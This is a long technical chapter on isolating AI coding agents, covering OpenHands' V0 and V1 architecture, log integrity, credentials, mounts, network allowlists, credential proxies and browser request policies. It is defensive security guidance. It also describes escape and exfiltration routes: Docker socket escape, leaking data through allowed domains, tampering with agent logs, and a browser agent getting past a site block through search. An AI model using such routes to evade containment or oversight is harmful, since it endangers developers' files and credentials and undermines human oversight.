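V0's backend was a program that ran outside the sandbox, called the model, and kept the event stream, a chronological record of the session. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues describe how the agent turned this stream into messages for the model at each step and parsed the reply. If the reply contained a shell command, the agent created a `CmdRunAction`, a small data object holding the command's text.

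The backend sent the action over HTTP to a server inside the container, which OpenHands had started for this task session. The server passed the command to a bash shell. It also tracked the shell's current directory, so a `cd` in one command still applied to the next.

`pytest` then ran in the container on the developer's actual project files, because Docker had mounted the workspace from the laptop instead of copying it. When the test failed, the server packed the output into an observation and returned it to the backend, which added it to the event stream. The model received the error message at its next step.

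OpenHands' *Backend Architecture* has a diagram of this division. The backend contains the model calls, the event stream and the stored data. The container holds only the server and the tools it operates: the shell, a Jupyter session for Python code and a browser.

### From a user's image to a runtime image

The container needs the project's software as well as OpenHands' own server. A developer may already have a Docker image with the right version of Python and the project's libraries, but that image does not contain the server. V0 therefore built a second image, called the runtime image, on top of the developer's.

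OpenHands first assembled a build folder with the server's source code and a Dockerfile, the instructions Docker follows to build an image. It then calculated a hash of the folder, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. It gave each runtime image two names. One contained the hash, as in `runtime:abc123def456`. The other contained the OpenHands version and the developer's image name, as in `runtime:oh_v0.9.3_ubuntu_tag_22.04`, and always pointed to the latest build of that combination.

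Before building an image, OpenHands looked for an existing one with the same hash and, if it found one, reused it unchanged. Otherwise it looked for the latest image with the same version and base, and built on top of that to avoid reinstalling all the dependencies. If it found neither, it built from scratch on the developer's image.

When OpenHands reuses a stored image, the same hash means the same image contents. Wang and colleagues write that this is always true, but a new build can produce different contents because the hash covers the build instructions and source code, not the packages that the build downloads. If an instruction installs the newest version of a library, two machines that build from the same folder a month apart can end up with different images under the same hash.

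The images were also large. Brennan (2025) wrote in *The Path to OpenHands v1* that the image in September 2025 was close to 10 gigabytes.

### The same command in the redesigned SDK

V1 is built around a software development kit (SDK), a library that other programs can use to run an agent. A short script can name a model, create an agent, open a conversation with the path of the project directory, and send the request to fix the test.

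To run the tests, the model outputs a tool call in JSON, a structured text format. The call names the terminal tool and gives the command as an argument. The SDK checks the argument against the tool's schema, which lists the tool's fields and their types, and turns a valid call into an action. A malformed call fails here, before anything runs. The SDK can also rate the action's risk and wait for the user's approval.

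Next, the tool's executor, which contains its working code, runs the command. Wang and colleagues keep the executor separate from the definitions of the action and the observation so that a tool's description can be sent between machines as plain data. The executor returns an observation, which the SDK converts into text for the model.

The SDK saves the action and the observation as separate events. It uses different event types for a completed tool call, an error in the agent software and an action that the user rejected. A failing test counts as a completed call because the tool ran and returned the test's output. Someone reading the log can therefore tell a bug in the project from a fault in OpenHands.

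The workspace determines where these steps run. In V1, "workspace" means both the project directory and the environment around it. If the script gives only a directory path, the SDK uses a local workspace. The model calls, tools and log share one process on the developer's laptop, and `pytest` runs with the developer's permissions.

The developer can switch to a container by importing `DockerWorkspace` and passing it to the conversation. The SDK then starts a container running a program called the agent server. The SDK converts the agent's configuration, including the model settings, into JSON and sends it to the server, which rebuilds the agent inside the container and runs the same loop there. The server sends each event back to the developer's script over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the server can send data at any time. When the script finishes with the workspace,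 the SDK stops and cleans up the container. A hosted workspace works the same way, but the agent server runs on a provider's machine.

The container in V0 received commands from an agent outside it. In V1, the agent itself moves into the container.

| Part | V0 | V1, local workspace | V1, Docker workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and test | In the container | On the host | In the container |
| Agent loop and model calls | Outside the container | On the host | In the container |
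| Key for the model | Outside the container | On the host | In the container, sent by the script |
| Event log | Outside the container | On the host | In the container, with events also sent to the script |

V0's layout is still in use elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes running the harness on the customer's own infrastructure and using the sandbox only for the work. Willison (2026) calls a similar layout an "external sandbox" and has released three servers for it. Anthropic, by contrast, puts Claude Code inside the boundary in every isolation set-up listed in its deployment guidance. The choice between the two layouts involves a trade-off.

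### Credentials inside the container

In V0, the backend called the model, so the container did not need the model key, possibly with minor exceptions. Some helper functions ran in the container's Python session and called a model themselves, for example to read an image, and these would have needed a key.

A V1 agent running in a container calls the model from there, so the model key has to be in the container too. OpenHands' *Agent Server Package* explains that the agent server encrypts model keys before storing them with a conversation. This protects the key if someone copies the stored files, but the running server has to decrypt the key to use it. The malicious package from the running example would run in the same container, and if it also ran as the same user, it could try to read the key from the server's memory or settings. An attacker who got the key could run up charges on the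 developer's account, up to the key's spending limit if it has one.

V0's container could run without an internet connection if the task didn't need one, because the backend made the model calls. A V1 container needs network access to the model's provider for as long as the agent runs, unless the model is on the same machine.

Running several conversations on one agent server creates another risk. Aikido (2026), a security company, found that SDK versions 1.1.0 to 1.22.0 copied model credentials into the server's environment variables, which all code in a process can read. On a server with several customers, one customer's conversation could read another's key, or use it by mistake and charge the wrong account. Version 1.22.1 fixed the flaw. The flaw affected conversations within one process, so running each conversation in its own container would have prevented the leak between them.

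The agent server also doesn't require a password or key by default from programs that connect to it. OpenHands warns users not to expose it to a public network without one, because anyone who can reach it can run commands and change files in the workspace. Users connecting from another machine should set a session key first.

### What the event log contains

V1 stores its log as a directory of small JSON files, one per event. Every event has an identifier, a time and a source. The log contains the messages, actions and observations, as well as the model's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, and internal events such as a pause. A separate file, `base_state.json`, holds values that change during the run, including the agent's status and its running costs.

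OpenHands only adds events to its log and never edits them, even when the history becomes too long for the model. When that happens, a component called the condenser summarizes older events, and the model receives the summary instead. OpenHands logs the summary as a new event with a list of the events it replaces, so a reader can see both what happened early in the run and what the model received later.

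If the laptop crashes while `pytest` is running, the SDK restarts by loading `base_state.json`, reading the events in order and looking for an action without an observation. Here that action is the test command, which marks where the run stopped. Wang and colleagues call this deterministic replay, but it only rebuilds the conversation. It does not rerun the old commands or restore the files and programs they affected. If the crash interrupted a package installation, the half-installed package is still there, and undoing the installation requires a snapshot like those DeltaBox makes.

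Logging this way adds very little overhead. Wang and colleagues took all 39,870 events from 433 conversations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and saved them again through V1's normal storage code.

| Measurement | Median | 95th percentile | Longest conversation (358 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving one event | 0.20 ms | 0.31 ms | – |
| Saving an action and its observation | 0.40 ms | 0.56 ms | – |
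| Reading back all events | 4.1 ms | 9.7 ms | 18.9 ms |
| Recovering from a crash | 7.4 ms | 14.9 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Storage per conversation | 380 KB | 1.4 MB | 3.4 MB |

The conversations averaged 92 events, which would take about 18 milliseconds to save in total, much less than the 1 to 30 seconds a single model call typically takes. A thousand conversations of the median size would fill only about 380 megabytes.

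Recovery takes 32.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation, according to Wang and colleagues' table. They give a figure of under 20 milliseconds in the text, which matches the time to read back the events without searching for an unfinished action. The difference doesn't matter in practice.

### How far the log can be trusted

A log is most useful as evidence if the agent whose actions it records cannot change it. V0 came fairly close to this because the backend kept the event stream outside the container, so a program in the container had no direct way to delete earlier entries. The program could still corrupt new entries, because the observations came from a server inside the container. A malicious package that took over that server could falsely report that the test had passed. Even then, the backend would have an accurate list of the commands it had sent.

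V1 gives up some of this separation. Wang and colleagues call the events immutable and the log append-only. OpenHands' own code follows these rules, but the operating system lets any program with write access change or delete the files. With a local workspace, every command the agent runs has the developer's permissions, including that write access. The agent server's default layout places the `conversations` directory beside `project`, where the agent works.

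A Docker workspace protects the laptop but moves the log into the container with the agent. The developer's script can partly remedy this by keeping its own copy of the events streamed to it. In the sample code in OpenHands' *Docker Sandbox*, the script registers a function that receives every event and adds it to a list. If the script also writes those events to a disk that the container cannot reach, later tampering in the container will not affect them. However, an attacker who takes control of the server sending the events can falsify any sent afterwards.

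This matters if people need the log after an attack to work out what an agent did, or if they need it to tell whether an agent cheated on a test. It matters little for debugging, the main everyday use of the log, because an agent that breaks a project by mistake has no reason to alter the record.

### Why the developers made sandboxing optional

The developers had several complaints about V0, and only some of them were about the sandbox.

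One problem was that the agent and sandbox could crash separately, as described earlier. If the container crashed halfway through the test run, for example, the agent continued with a history that no longer matched the files and shell. Another problem was that, on shared servers, one user's agent could visit many web pages, produce oversized screenshots and use up the memory that other users' agents needed.

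The event stream added to the confusion. The agent, the user and the sandbox all posted events to it and watched it for new ones. Brennan writes that there were few guarantees about the order in which messages arrived. He takes the blame for this design, parts of which he worked out when OpenHands suddenly became popular.

Some users wanted to run tools directly on their own machines, but V0 had no clean way to do that. The developers added exceptions that bypassed the container, and ended up maintaining separate sandbox and local versions of the same tools, which became inconsistent over time.

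The last complaint concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP appeared after the developers had designed V0. In a container, MCP tools have no access to the user's files, logins or code editor unless someone passes these in.

The team decided that sandboxing should be "opt-in, not universal", a principle it repeats in OpenHands' *Design Principles*. It had considered keeping the container mandatory or dropping it altogether, and saw making it optional as a compromise.

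Only the last complaint, about tools that need local access, is an argument for running on the host, and it applies to people who use such tools. Crashes that leave the agent and the sandbox out of sync are a reason to put both in the same place, which V1 does inside a container as well as outside one. Duplicated tools are a reason for a common interface, which V1 also has. As a practical reason to run on the host, Brennan adds that a command-line program running directly on the workstation needs fewer other packages, and that the old one took several minutes to install.

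### Results of the redesign

The developers tested V1's reliability by running both versions side by side in production for 15 days. Wang and colleagues collected the errors from the logs of failed conversations and excluded those from the model's provider, such as requests refused because a user had exceeded a rate limit. V0 had 78.0 remaining errors per 1,000 conversations and V1 had 30.0, or 61% fewer.

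Most of V0's errors came from communication between its separate parts. In the hosted service, the backend and the sandbox ran in different pods, the units in which the cluster software Kubernetes runs containers. Failed authentication between pods caused 43.0 errors per 1,000 conversations. Another 18.8 per 1,000 occurred when the backend tried to use a sandbox that wasn't ready, and 3.1 came from connection failures and timeouts. V1 had none of these errors because its agent and tools run together.

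V1 introduced new errors, at a rate of 29.7 per 1,000 conversations. Most came from a bug in the condenser that appeared when the team added support for models' extended reasoning. The developers have since fixed the bug, so the current rate may be lower, but they give no figure from after the fix.

These results measure reliability, not security. An agent that deleted the wrong directory or sent a token to an attacker without triggering an error would not have counted as a failure. The improvement came from placing the agent and its tools together, which a V1 Docker workspace also does, so the results do not favour running without a container. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they divided users between the versions, a common weakness of live rollouts, but the causes they identify are specific enough that the redesign is a far more likely explanation for the improvement than a difference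 between users.

The agent performed at least as well after the redesign. With the model Claude Sonnet 4, V0 and V1 each solved 68.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, V0 solved 64.6% and V1 solved 72.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to extended reasoning, which only V1 supported, so where the commands ran does not explain it.

### Three products with different defaults

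Whether a new user of OpenHands gets a sandbox depends on which OpenHands product they install.

The SDK runs commands on the host by default, even if a script specifies no workspace. OpenHands' *Conversation* lists this mode's isolation as "process-level", which could mislead readers. The operating system separates the memory of different processes, but the agent in the running example could still read the developer's keys.

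OpenHands' Docker-based web application has the opposite default. OpenHands' *Overview* describes three sandbox providers. The Docker provider is the default and runs the agent server in a container. The remote provider runs it in another environment, usually a hosted one. The process provider runs it as an ordinary program on the user's machine, and the team labels it "unsafe, but fast". Some deployments still select the provider through an environment variable called `RUNTIME`, after the old name for a sandbox. Despite its name, the process sandbox provides no isolation, as the team warns in OpenHands' *Process Sandbox*. The team recommends it only for controlled environments, for example where Docker is unavailable or a bug appears only outside a container.

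By November 2026, however, the OpenHands team had labelled this application a legacy product and stopped actively maintaining the command-line program that launched it. New users were meant to install its replacement, Agent Canvas, a browser interface that can also control other companies' agents, such as Claude Code and Codex. Canvas sends requests to a backend and displays the results. OpenHands' *Agent Canvas Architecture* states that it is neither an agent nor a sandbox. What the agent can reach depends on where the backend runs.

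By default, that backend runs directly on the user's machine. OpenHands' *Agent Canvas Overview* sets out the alternatives.

| Set-up for Agent Canvas | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Local installation (default) | The local file system, with the user's permissions |
| Docker | The container and the directories the user mounts in it |
| Virtual machine or dedicated computer | That machine |
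| OpenHands Cloud | A sandbox that OpenHands manages |

OpenHands's older guide to the Docker provider is still online and can confuse readers. It describes Docker as the default and recommended option for most users, but it directs anyone who wants a maintained local installation to Agent Canvas. A developer who follows that advice and chooses the ordinary installation does not get the container that the guide recommends.

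### The case against an unsafe default

Wang and colleagues write that optional sandboxing preserves flexibility "without sacrificing safety". This is true for users who turn the sandbox on, but V1 is less safe than V0 for everyone else, because V0 also protected people who had never thought about sandboxing, like most of the non-users in Prasakis's survey.

In its installation guide for Agent Canvas, OpenHands warns users to treat agents as untrusted and to use a container, sandbox or virtual machine for a tighter boundary. It recommends Docker there for those who "specifically want sandboxing", and on the product page, *Agent Canvas*, it advertises that no Docker is required. This is hard to reconcile with its advice on the process provider, which it calls unsafe. The standard installation of Agent Canvas is technically almost the same, because both run an agent server as an ordinary program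 on the user's machine.

Automations make the local default riskier. Agent Canvas can start an agent on a schedule or in response to a GitHub event, and the product page suggests that the user do something harder in the meantime. An agent that responds to events on a public repository will read text written by strangers. In the default installation, it does this while nobody is watching and has access to the developer's home directory.

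The OpenHands team has itself argued for strong isolation in *Agent Sandboxing*, which it published after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The team calls the sandbox the "last line of defense" against unexpected behaviour and recommends giving agents no outbound network path where possible. The article is partly an advertisement for the company's Enterprise product, which runs every agent in a container, but its argument applies equally to an agent on a laptop.

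There is still a case for the local default, because a developer who first has to install Docker and build an image with the project's tools may give up, or may pass so many directories and credentials into the container that it protects very little. But none of OpenHands' providers uses operating-system restrictions like those in Codex. These would be a useful middle option, since they don't require Docker and could still stop an agent from deleting the home directory.

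Agent Canvas has a stronger option for people who have Docker. With the setting `OH_CONVERSATION_RUNTIME=docker`, the interface and an outer agent server stay on the host, and each conversation gets a container with its own agent server. OpenHands' *Run Each Conversation in Its Own Docker Container* lists the restrictions on these containers. Processes run under the developer's user ID, not as an administrator. They have none of the special privileges that Linux can grant to a program, and they cannot gain any. By default, each container can use 4 gigabytes of memory, two processor cores and 512 processes. It stops after 20 minutes without activity and starts again when the developer returns to the conversation. Each container also has its own encryption key for stored secrets, so a program that breaks into one conversation does not get the key to the others.

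The container can access three directories on the host, which hold the project, the conversation's log, and its settings and other stored data. The log therefore survives when Docker removes the container, but the agent's commands can still access it, as in an ordinary Docker workspace.

In the running example, `pytest` would run in this container without access to the developer's keys or other projects. It could still change any file in the project directory, which would include the `.env` file with the cloud token. OpenHands suggests using a dedicated workspace if the agent should not modify existing files. The developer could give the agent a fresh copy of the repository without the `.env` file.

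## Limiting files, network access and credentials

After choosing an isolation mechanism, the developer has to decide which files, network destinations and credentials to allow in the sandbox. The safest procedure is to start with an empty sandbox and no network, then add only what the task needs. Starting with everything and removing things works less well, because a missing file causes an error at once, but an unnecessary one goes unnoticed.

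### Three ways to share a project

A mount makes a directory on the host appear inside the sandbox. With a read-write mount, the agent edits the developer's own files, and each change appears on the host as soon as the agent saves it. This suits someone who is following the work in an editor. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the ordinary start command for Docker Sandboxes mounts the current directory read-write.

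In OpenHands' Docker-based web application, the user chooses mounts with the environment variable `SANDBOX_VOLUMES`. Each entry has a host path, a container path and an optional mode, separated by colons, and commas separate the entries. For example, `$PWD:/workspace:rw` gives the agent the current directory to work on, and `/path/to/dataset:/data:ro` adds a data set that it can only read. A mount is read-write unless the user specifies `ro`. OpenHands' *Docker Runtime*, the guide for V0, warns that there is "nothing stopping the OpenHands agent from deleting or modifying any files" in a mounted workspace. The guide for V1 has a milder note that the agent can modify anything mounted read-write there.

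A read-write mount can also expose files outside the mounted directory through hard links. A hard link is a second name for a stored file. If a file in the workspace is a hard link to a file elsewhere, an agent's edits to it change the other file too. Docker warns that its file access policies do not prevent this, because they check only the path in the workspace. Some package managers create hard links to save disk space, so a project can contain them without the developer knowing.

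A read-only mount lets the agent read the original files but not change them. It works well for documentation, data sets and a second project that the agent needs to consult. On its own it is not enough for fixing a bug, because the agent needs to edit the source.

The third option is a private clone, a separate copy of the Git repository that the agent can change freely. Docker Sandboxes has a clone mode that works in four steps:

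1. Docker mounts the developer's repository read-only in the microVM.
2. The sandbox makes a clone of it inside the microVM, and the agent works there.
3. The sandbox offers the clone to the host as a Git remote, a source from which the developer can fetch changes.
4. The developer fetches the agent's branch, reads it and decides whether to merge it.

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a home-made sandbox with nearly the same arrangement. The developer fetches the agent's branches at the end of the day and merges them or picks out individual commits.

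| Method | Can the agent change the original files? | Can it read `.env`? | How changes return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-write mount | Yes | Yes | Immediately |
| Read-only mount | No | Yes | They don't |
| Docker's clone mode | No | Yes, through the read-only mount | The developer fetches and merges them |
| Clone made on the host and mounted alone | No, if it shares no hard links | No, unless someone committed it | The developer fetches and merges them |

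As the `.env` column shows, the agent can still read `.env` in clone mode. The agent's clone does not contain the token, because Git copies only committed files, but the read-only mount covers the whole working directory, including files that Git ignores. The developer in the running example can avoid this by making the clone on the laptop and sharing only that clone. The developer should use `git clone --no-hardlinks`, because a local clone otherwise shares its stored history with the original through hard links. The clone's history will still contain any secret that someone committed and later deleted.

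A clone lacks uncommitted changes, local settings and any large data files that Git does not track, which is inconvenient for people who work in an untidy directory, as most do. In a study of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, Rashidi found that users typically had to either give the agent unrestricted access to their files or approve its actions constantly. Cloning avoids that choice. The study proposes building staged changes into the file system, so that a person can inspect and reverse them. A private clone provides a simple version of this using Git, which developers already know.

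### Files that do harm after the run

Many files in a project contain instructions for other programs. A Git hook is a script that runs when someone commits or pushes. An editor's task file can start a command when someone opens the project, and a continuous integration file tells a server what to run after a push. Build files and coding agents' own settings can also contain commands. A sandboxed agent can write any of these files without breaking a rule, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then runs the commands with the developer's permissions. The harm may come days later, when nobody connects it with the agent.

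In July 2026, The Next Web reported that Pillar Security had found similar weaknesses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and that the makers had fixed most of the weaknesses (*Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*).

One defence is to mount the project read-write and then mount configuration paths such as `.git/hooks` and `.vscode` on top of it as read-only. A list of protected paths is never complete, though, because new tools bring new configuration files. The list also cannot include build files, which an agent has to edit to add a dependency.

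Docker advises users to treat files from a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The developer should read the changes as plain text before opening the project in an editor, because opening it can run code in it. The developer should also check Git hooks separately, since they are inside the `.git` directory and `git diff` does not show them.

Giving the agent a private clone of the repository makes its changes easier to review. Git does not transfer hooks or local settings when a developer fetches a branch, so an altered hook stays in the sandbox. Every file that does arrive is tracked and appears in the diff. The diff can still contain a harmful build file, so the developer still has to read it. If the diff is large, the developer can at least list the changed files and reject any configuration change that the task did not call for, such as an edit to the continuous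 integration settings when the task was to fix a file reader.

The clipboard is a smaller route back to the host. Programs in a local Docker sandbox can write text to it, and Docker recommends that users who have run untrusted code check the clipboard before pasting.

### Docker's control socket

A user's `docker` commands go to a background program, the Docker daemon, through a special file called a socket. The daemon normally has administrator rights on the host. It creates containers and gives them access to whatever directories the command specifies.

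Some developers mount this socket in a sandbox so that the agent can build images or start the project's database. The agent can then have the daemon create a new container that is free of the limits on the agent's own container and could have the host's files mounted in it. An earlier version of Docker's sandbox had an option to share the socket, and Docker's *Advanced configurations* warned that an agent with this access could control every container on the machine and might escape. Mounting the socket read-only does not solve the problem, because the agent can still send commands through it.

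Docker Sandboxes now runs a second Docker daemon inside each microVM. The agent can use it to build images and start containers, which all stay in the microVM. However, local MCP servers that the user connects through Docker's gateway run on the host with the host's permissions, so a tool that starts containers through one of them uses the host's daemon.

### No network or a few domains

The simplest and strongest rule for outbound traffic is to block all of it. Vercel, a hosting company that also rents out sandboxes, offers a mode that does this. The mode also blocks DNS, the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses. DNS must be blocked too because a program can send data out in the name it looks up. By default, Vercel allows all outbound traffic. A new Docker sandbox blocks outbound traffic except to destinations that a rule permits, according to Docker's *Default security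 posture*.

Without network access, the agent in the running example could not install its package. An agent that runs inside the sandbox, as in a V1 Docker workspace, could not reach its model either. One remedy is to change the network rules during the run. Modal's *Networking and security*, a guide from another sandbox provider, suggests broad access while the agent installs dependencies and tighter rules afterwards. Secrets should enter the sandbox only after the rules have tightened, so that any malicious package still there from the installation cannot send them out.

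A domain allowlist permits connections to listed domains and blocks the rest. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the filter relies on the host name, which a program normally sends unencrypted when it opens a connection. Modal checks that name against the list and looks up its IP address itself, so a program cannot send an allowed name and connect to a different address. Because Modal never decrypts the traffic, it cannot check the full URL or the contents.

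Programs must also be unable to bypass the filter. Many programs use a proxy, a server that forwards their traffic, only because they are configured to, and a hostile program can ignore that setting. In Winninger's sandbox, firewall rules on the host reject any traffic from the agent that does not go through the proxy. They also block access to addresses on the local network, such as those of the developer's other machines.

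OpenHands users who run the Docker application have to restrict network access themselves. OpenHands recommends a separate Docker network for isolation, but an ordinary Docker network still has internet access. Docker's `--internal` option removes it. The user can then connect a filtering proxy to both the internal network and an ordinary one, so that the sandbox can reach the internet only through the proxy.

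A small error in an allowlist can block a necessary site or allow a risky one. In Docker's rules, `example.com` does not match its subdomains, and `*.example.com` does not match `example.com` itself. Docker's *Policies* includes a sample rule that allows `*.pypi.org` for installing Python packages. By Docker's definition, this rule leaves out `pypi.org`, where Python's installer looks up packages, but includes `upload.pypi.org`, where anyone with an account can publish them. Listing exact hostnames instead of using the wildcard avoids both problems.

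The developer will probably leave a domain that the project needs off the allowlist. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* tells staff to find the domain in the log of blocked requests and then allow it for that project. This is a good way to build the list, as long as the developer checks why the agent requested the domain, because a planted instruction would produce the same kind of log entry.

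### How an allowed domain can carry data out

An allowlist controls which servers receive data, but many servers pass it on to other people. For example, `github.com` hosts both the developer's repositories and strangers' repositories, and a filter that checks only host names cannot distinguish uploads to them. Docker warns that agents could leak data through such domains, and that some techniques disguise a request to one site as a request to another site behind the same service.

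Broad domain patterns increase the risk of data leaking through allowed domains. Docker's *Security model* notes that its default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides the AI models it is there for. Some of those services store files for any customer, so an attacker can use an account there to receive stolen data. The model provider's domain poses the same risk, because an attacker can have an account there too.

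Before allowing a domain, the developer should ask who can read the data sent to it. A package index that only serves downloads exposes little to strangers, although its operator can see every request. If a site lets anyone open an account and store files, the agent could leak source code through it.

The filter can also be faulty. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering that could let an agent leak data past the sandbox's allowlist.

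### Rules for single requests

A filtering proxy can apply finer rules if it decrypts the traffic. To do this, it presents its own certificate to programs in the sandbox, which must be set up to trust it. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox that Winninger compares with the home-made one, works this way and can allow or refuse a request by its method and path. The method distinguishes fetching a page (GET) from sending data (POST), and the path identifies the page or repository. A rule could let the agent read one repository on GitHub and refuse everything else on the site.

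Winninger chose not to decrypt traffic, so the proxy can't read its contents and can only apply rules based on host names. Decryption also breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate. Even with decryption, a rule that allows GET requests but blocks POST requests can let data out, because a URL can carry data to the server.

Browser agents are hard to restrict because the same action can have different effects. A click at a certain point on the screen may open an email or delete it. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked a browser agent from going directly to the site Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

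ceLLMate, a Chrome extension by Meng and colleagues, checks the requests that clicks produce. It uses an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to actions. On GitLab, a site for hosting code, a POST request to a certain settings address means "add an SSH key", whichever button caused it. Policies then allow an action, deny it or set a condition. A condition can depend on the page's contents, such as a shopping total below $50. An agent could evade this limit by placing two $49 orders, so a policy can also count requests. ceLLMate refuses requests to unrelated sites by default.

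A language model chooses the policies for each task, and the user confirms them. The model reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a hostile web page cannot influence the choice. In tests on shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, three models chose exactly the right policies 94% to 100% of the time. On shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a maximum price, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. Some errors gave the agent too much permission, and a user who confirms without reading would not catch them.

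Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement by assuming that an attacker had already taken full control of an agent whose task was to comment on or upvote a GitLab issue. They wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted an attacker's goals, including deleting a project and creating an access token, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. The result shows that the mechanism works when the sitemap is right, without relying on a model to recognise an attack. But all 12 attacks needed actions that the policy prohibited. The policy permitted comments, and ceLLMate does not check their content, so an agent could still post private text in one.

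ceLLMate caused a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with 100 entries in the sitemap (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 (15% longer). The main obstacle is that somebody has to write and maintain a sitemap for every site. Meng and colleagues wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand, and they hope that site owners will publish their own. Actions missing from a sitemap may go unprotected, and ceLLMate does not yet check WebSocket traffic.

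A browser extension controls only the browser, and ceLLMate assumes an agent that can only use web pages. A coding agent with a shell can also send requests from the shell. It would not automatically have the browser's logged-in sessions there, but it could still leak whatever it has read. Request-level rules in the browser therefore need to be combined with an egress filter around the whole sandbox.

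### Credentials the agent can use

Programs usually receive credentials through environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts. Nearly every tool supports them, but they also expose credentials to programs that don't need them, including a malicious package's installer. Docker told users of its earlier sandbox to pass only test keys this way. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox that gives each tool call its own narrow permissions instead of ones that last for the whole session.

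OpenHands' SecretRegistry limits exposure in a similar way. As Wang and colleagues describe it, each conversation has its own registry, and tools get secrets only when they run. Before the shell tool runs a command, it searches the command for the names of registered secrets. It exports those secrets as environment variables, then replaces their values in the output with `<secret-hidden>`. A secret can also come from a function that fetches a fresh token, and the user can change a secret during the run.

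Suppose the developer registers the cloud token as `CLOUD_TOKEN`. The command that installs the package does not mention that name, so the registry does not pass the token to the installer. If a later command prints the token by mistake, the model and the event log receive only the mask. Masking the token in both places is useful because logs get copied and shared, and anything the model reads also goes to its provider.

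Masking does not protect a token from the program that receives it. If the agent runs a test with `CLOUD_TOKEN` in the command, the test program and the packages it loads have access to the real value. They can use the token to delete files in the cloud account or send it to any server that the network rules allow. OpenHands masks the text that comes back, but a program can misuse the token without printing it. Simple text replacement also misses a token printed in a different encoding. An exported variable normally stays in a shell until the shell closes, so later commands in the same shell may inherit it.

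A credential proxy keeps keys out of the sandbox. In Docker Sandboxes, the program inside sends its request without the real key, and a proxy on the host adds the key before forwarding the request to the service. A malicious package that searches the sandbox's files and memory therefore won't find the key.

The agent can still use the key through the proxy for as long as the run lasts. Adding the credential through a proxy would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's production database. Because the proxy only protects the key from theft, the account's permissions have to protect against misuse. A read-only token that works only on a test account and expires within an hour leaves much less room for misuse.

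Developers use SSH keys to log in to servers and push code. By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards requests from the sandbox to the SSH agent, a program on the host that holds these keys. The keys never leave the host, but Docker notes that any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to authenticate or sign something. Developers who don't need the coding agent to push code are better off turning this forwarding off.

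A proxy could also solve the problem of the model key in OpenHands' V1 containers. The developer would run the proxy on the host, direct the agent's model calls to it and store the real key only there. OpenShell similarly removes any credential that the sandbox sends with a model call, then routes the call. Removing these credentials also prevents a program in the sandbox from using an attacker's own account with the same provider, provided that the proxy is the only route to that provider.

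### Time, memory and processes

Resource limits mostly protect against accidents, such as a test that never ends or a script that keeps starting copies of itself. They also keep a hijacked sandbox from occupying the whole machine. Winninger's container is limited to 200 processes and fixed shares of memory and processor time. OpenHands allows 512 processes in each conversation's container. Linux counts every thread towards these limits, so a browser or a parallel build can reach Winninger's limit with fewer than 200 processes.

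A sandbox needs two time limits, one for each command and one for the whole run. The first stops a hanging test and returns control to the agent, and the second stops an agent that keeps trying the same fix. An idle limit does neither, because an agent stuck in a loop is never idle. The harness or the host must enforce the limit on the whole run, because a program inside the sandbox could switch off its own timer.

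The agent's instructions should include these limits. When a container runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process in it, and the agent may receive only the word "Killed" or the exit code 137. An agent that does not know the cause can spend several turns debugging correct code.

### A policy for the running example

The policy below is for fixing the failing test and assumes that OpenHands runs in a container with the agent inside. The time figures are reasonable starting points for a small project.

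| Resource | Setting | Legitimate task that this breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | A clone made without hard links, mounted read-write | Testing the developer's uncommitted changes |
| Documentation | A saved copy of the page, mounted read-only | Following a link to another page |
| Hooks, editor and integration settings | Changes rejected in review | Repairing the integration settings |
| Docker socket | Not mounted | Starting the project's database in a container |
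| Network destinations | `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` and the model proxy | Installing a package directly from GitHub |
| Cloud token | Left out, with a dummy value if the program needs one to start | Testing against the real cloud service |
| Model key | Added by the proxy on the host, with a spending limit | Finishing a long task after the money runs out |
| SSH agent | Off | Pushing a branch |
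| Time | 10 minutes per command, 1 hour per run | Running a very slow test suite |
| Memory | 4 gigabytes | Loading a large data file |
| Processes | 512 | Running many tests in parallel |

The developer leaves the documentation site off the list of allowed destinations because its owner is unknown and could receive data through the URLs that the agent requests. Saving the page beforehand takes a minute and removes that channel. The saved text can still contain a planted instruction, but an agent that follows it will find no token and few places to send the source code. If the agent needs several pages to work with the package, the developer can save those too, or allow the site and accept the risk if the code is not especially sensitive.

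In OpenHands' Docker application, you can define both mounts in one setting, `SANDBOX_VOLUMES=$HOME/agent-copy:/workspace:rw,$HOME/saved-docs:/data:ro`. The network rules, model proxy and time limits need separate tools.

When the agent reports that the test passes, the developer fetches its branch from the clone and reads the diff as text. The developer then runs the original tests on the new code in a fresh sandbox with the network off. That sandbox needs the new package, which can be included in the sandbox's image. The code goes into the developer's own directory, where the editor and build tools will act on it, only after these checks.

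## Deciding which commands need approval

A sandbox limits what a command can affect, whatever the reason for running it. In an approval check, a person, a rule or a model decides whether to allow a command before it runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the first approach containment and the second supervision. Claude Code started with supervision. It read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network.

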